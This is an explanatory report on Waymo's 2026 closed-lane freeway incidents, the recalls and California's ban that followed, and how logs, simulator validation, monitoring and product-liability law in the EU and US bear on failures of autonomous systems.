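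### Waymo and the closed lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed parts of freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) documents the events up to the first recall. The main accounts of the autumn events are KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), which quotes the California regulator, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), which describes the later recall documents.

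| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways with updated software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
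| 9 November | Three more, when cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from the state's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of all 4,488 vehicles, with no fix ready |

Another incident contributed to California's decision. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes slow a whole freeway by weaving a patrol car across the lanes with its lights on. On 10 November a Waymo car tried to get past such a "traffic break" and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

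The regulator called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its order covers both commercial rides and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

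In NHTSA's report on the first recall, the box for a description of the cause is empty. Elsewhere, the report says the cars failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It doesn't mention a world model, and a car without one could make the same mistakes.

Public summaries can omit even this much detail. The OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the events to a failure to recognise and avoid the zones. A researcher searching the database for failures caused by wrong priorities could easily miss this case.

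### Separating a perception error from a prediction error

A sufficiently detailed log would help engineers distinguish four faults that can all put a car in a closed lane.

| Fault | What the log would contain |
|---|---|
| Perception | The cones are visible in the camera images but missing from the list of detected objects |
| Interpretation | The cones are on the list, but the system records the lane as open |
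| Prediction | The system records a closed lane and expects the path to stay clear, but a truck pulls out |
| Priority | The system recognises the closure and predicts events correctly, but rates another hazard as worse |

A failure to recognise a construction zone could be either of the first two. An earlier Waymo recall is easier to classify. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down but fail to stop. The cars had detected the water, so the fault came later in the process.

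To find a prediction error, engineers compare the state that the system predicted for a given moment with the state it recorded when that moment came. If it made the prediction k steps ahead, the error is

d = |ẑₜ₊ₖ − zₜ₊ₖ|

where ẑ is the predicted state and z the recorded one. But a car that never detects the cones will predict an open lane and later record an open lane, so d is zero. The system's own log would then make a serious perception error look like a perfect prediction. Only the camera images, or another vehicle's recording, can expose it.

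Predictions about rejected actions are harder to check. Suppose a car enters a closed lane because it predicts that if it brakes, a lorry behind will hit it. Since the car didn't brake, nobody observed what would have happened. The log should therefore include the predicted results of the main alternatives, so that engineers can test those predictions against measurements.

Suppose both vehicles were travelling at 25 metres a second. The car can slow by 6 metres a second every second, so it would have stopped in 25²/(2 × 6) = 52 metres. The lorry can slow by 5 and its driver needs a second to react, so it would have stopped in 25 + 25²/(2 × 5) = 88 metres. A gap of about 36 metres would therefore have been enough to avoid a collision. If the recording shows the lorry 50 metres behind, the car could have braked safely and its prediction was wrong. If the lorry was 20 metres behind, the prediction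 was right, and the engineers should ask why the car hadn't reacted to the closure earlier.

### Feeding the failure back into the simulator

After an event like those on the freeways, engineers should recreate the closure in their simulator and first run the software version that failed. If it stays out of the closed lane in the simulation, the simulator is missing something that mattered on the road, perhaps the glare of headlights on wet cones, and the same result from a new version would not show that the problem is fixed. Once the simulator reproduces the failure, engineers can vary the lighting, traffic and spacing of the cones, and keep some real events out of training to test the repair.

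They should also check how often the simulator predicted such failures. Suppose it predicted one wrongful entry per 10,000 closures, and the fleet then passed 20,000 closures. The expected number of entries is two. If there were eleven, as in Waymo's autumn figures, the probability of a result at least that high would be

P = Σₖ₌₁₁^∞ e⁻² 2ᵏ/k! ≈ 0.000008

or about one in 120,000. The cars' errors aren't fully independent, because three of them occurred on the same day. Counting those three as one leaves nine events and a probability of about one in 4,200, which is still strong evidence that the simulator is wrong. Until engineers correct it, the vehicle authority should stop accepting its results for closed lanes.

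This calculation needs the number of closures that the cars passed safely, which incident reports normally leave out. Reporting rules should require this number, at least for the conditions in which a system has already failed.

### A good safety record with a dangerous gap

Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the same reduction as 82%. Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

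An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). However, Hughes (2026) argues in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The 68% figure is therefore less certain than the finding that Waymo's vehicles crash less often.

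California's ban is compatible with these figures. An average over millions of miles, most of them away from construction, is weak evidence of how the cars handle closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven autumn events. But even if the events were independent, that record would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 24 per cent, because at that rate eleven events would still pass without a collision about 5 per cent of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The regulator removed that danger by barring the cars from freeways and let the service on city streets continue.

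### What a recall can fix

Waymo can carry out most recalls by changing software. It owns all the affected vehicles, so it doesn't have to find customers or persuade them to visit a garage. In June it updated every car capable of driverless operation within two weeks. In November it filed a second recall, over how its cars respond to police directing traffic by hand, after installing the fix. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who then disappeared from view.

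But a quick repair may not work. Waymo's June update was supposed to help the car recognize construction zones, give them more priority over other hazards and slow down when it might be in one, but the autumn events still happened. NHTSA has also asked whether the school-bus update failed, because most of the violations it is investigating happened after Waymo installed that update.

Regulators should therefore require evidence that a software repair works. In June, Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing the update. California will now lift its ban only when Waymo shows that its fix works. The evidence could include replays of the old failures in a validated simulator and test-track runs with staged closures in layouts that the developers haven't seen.

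After a failure, temporarily limiting where a system operates is often the best first response. After the flood recall, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). A company can impose such a limit in hours, before it understands the fault. Makers of household robots would find this much harder, because their customers own the machines and may have switched off updates.

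### Who pays when somebody is hurt

Waymo developed its driving system and also owns and operates the cars, so an injured person knows whom to sue. Other systems divide these roles. Suppose a start-up builds a world model, a manufacturer uses it in a shuttle's planner, a city runs the shuttle, and a separate company employs the remote supervisors. The shuttle skids on a wet street and injures a cyclist. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking whether the deployer used the system outside the setting where it was tested, whether the operator had enough information to override it, and whether the sensors suited the model.

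| Role | Possible failing | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the start-up | It knew the model gave wet roads too much grip and didn't warn the manufacturer | Validation results and list of known faults |
| Integrator: the manufacturer | It fitted cameras that the model couldn't handle | Sensor settings and test results |
| Deployer: the city | It ran the shuttle in heavier rain than the approval allowed | Weather and route records |
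| Operator: the supervisors' employer | It gave each supervisor too many shuttles to watch | Warnings shown and time taken to respond |

More than one of these could be true, and the cyclist can't be expected to work out which. Some laws solve this problem by making one party liable to the victim first, as German law does with the keeper of a vehicle. The companies can then use the logs to divide the cost among themselves.

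#### The EU's new directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on product liability treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Manufacturers are also liable for defects they introduce through updates or fail to correct with a necessary safety update, as long as the software is under their control.

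The cyclist could claim against the shuttle's manufacturer, and also against the start-up if its defective model is a component of the shuttle. A world model that was used only to train the planner, and never runs in the vehicle, is hard to fit within the definition of a component. The cyclist would then probably have to rely on the claim against the manufacturer, which could try to recover the money from the start-up under their contract. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its product is still liable for the product.

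The directive makes logs important in court. A judge can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The judge can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer whose only record of the inferred state is an unreadable vector may find this presumption hard to rebut. Disclosure orders only reach logs that exist, so safety law still has to require companies to keep them.

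A manufacturer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence shouldn't help the maker of the skidding shuttle, even though world models lack an adequate benchmark, because a braking test on a wet track would have revealed the fault.

#### American product law

US product liability is mainly state law. Claimants usually have to show a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. For a design defect, many states require them to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A good log could help them do this by letting engineers replay the recorded scene with different software. If the previous version stops the machine in time, the claimant has a practical example of a safer design.

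The supplier of a component is generally liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. A start-up that only publishes a general world model therefore faces less risk of liability than one that helps a manufacturer tune it for wet roads. This could discourage developers from helping manufacturers with safety, so contracts should state who is responsible for the results. Courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

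Recalls create less legal risk than manufacturers may fear. In federal courts, a claimant generally can't use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, which removes one reason to delay a safety update.

Existing cases give limited guidance because most involve a human driver. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and the driver responsible for the rest. If a driverless shuttle crashed, the companies behind it would have to divide all of the responsibility among themselves.

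### Whether monitoring and liability can replace testing

Tran suggests that regulation may shift towards monitoring, recalls and liability if tests before deployment work less well for world models. The Waymo case gives this some support. Monitoring in service revealed faults that earlier checks had missed, and the company and the regulator took the cars off freeways before the closed-lane events injured anyone.

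But the conditions were unusually favourable. One company could observe and update the whole fleet, the regulator could restrict the company's permits, and the failures were easy to notice. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model may not know who uses it. A city that relies on a faulty model for its evacuation plan may see no failures until there is a fire.

Liability is also limited because a company can't pay more than it has. If a start-up with $2 million in assets and no insurance causes $20 million in harm, it can pay for at most a tenth of it. It therefore has less reason to prevent a large accident than a company that would bear the whole loss. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers might demand better tests before offering cover. But they would have trouble setting a price without records of how often similar systems fail.

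The separate monitoring software that Tran mentions could compare each of a world model's predictions with the next camera image and slow the machine when the two differ. It should use its own perception system, or it may miss the same cones. It would also have to act early enough, because a car travelling at 104 km/h on the wet road, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, needs about 107 metres to stop. A warning 50 metres before the cones would come too late.

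A regulator can reasonably accept more uncertainty before deployment when failures are likely to be minor, visible and easy to correct. A warehouse robot that sometimes drops a soft toy can go into service with modest tests and a good log. For a shuttle that might hit a child, monitoring should supplement the staged tests, because the first failure reported in service could be a death.
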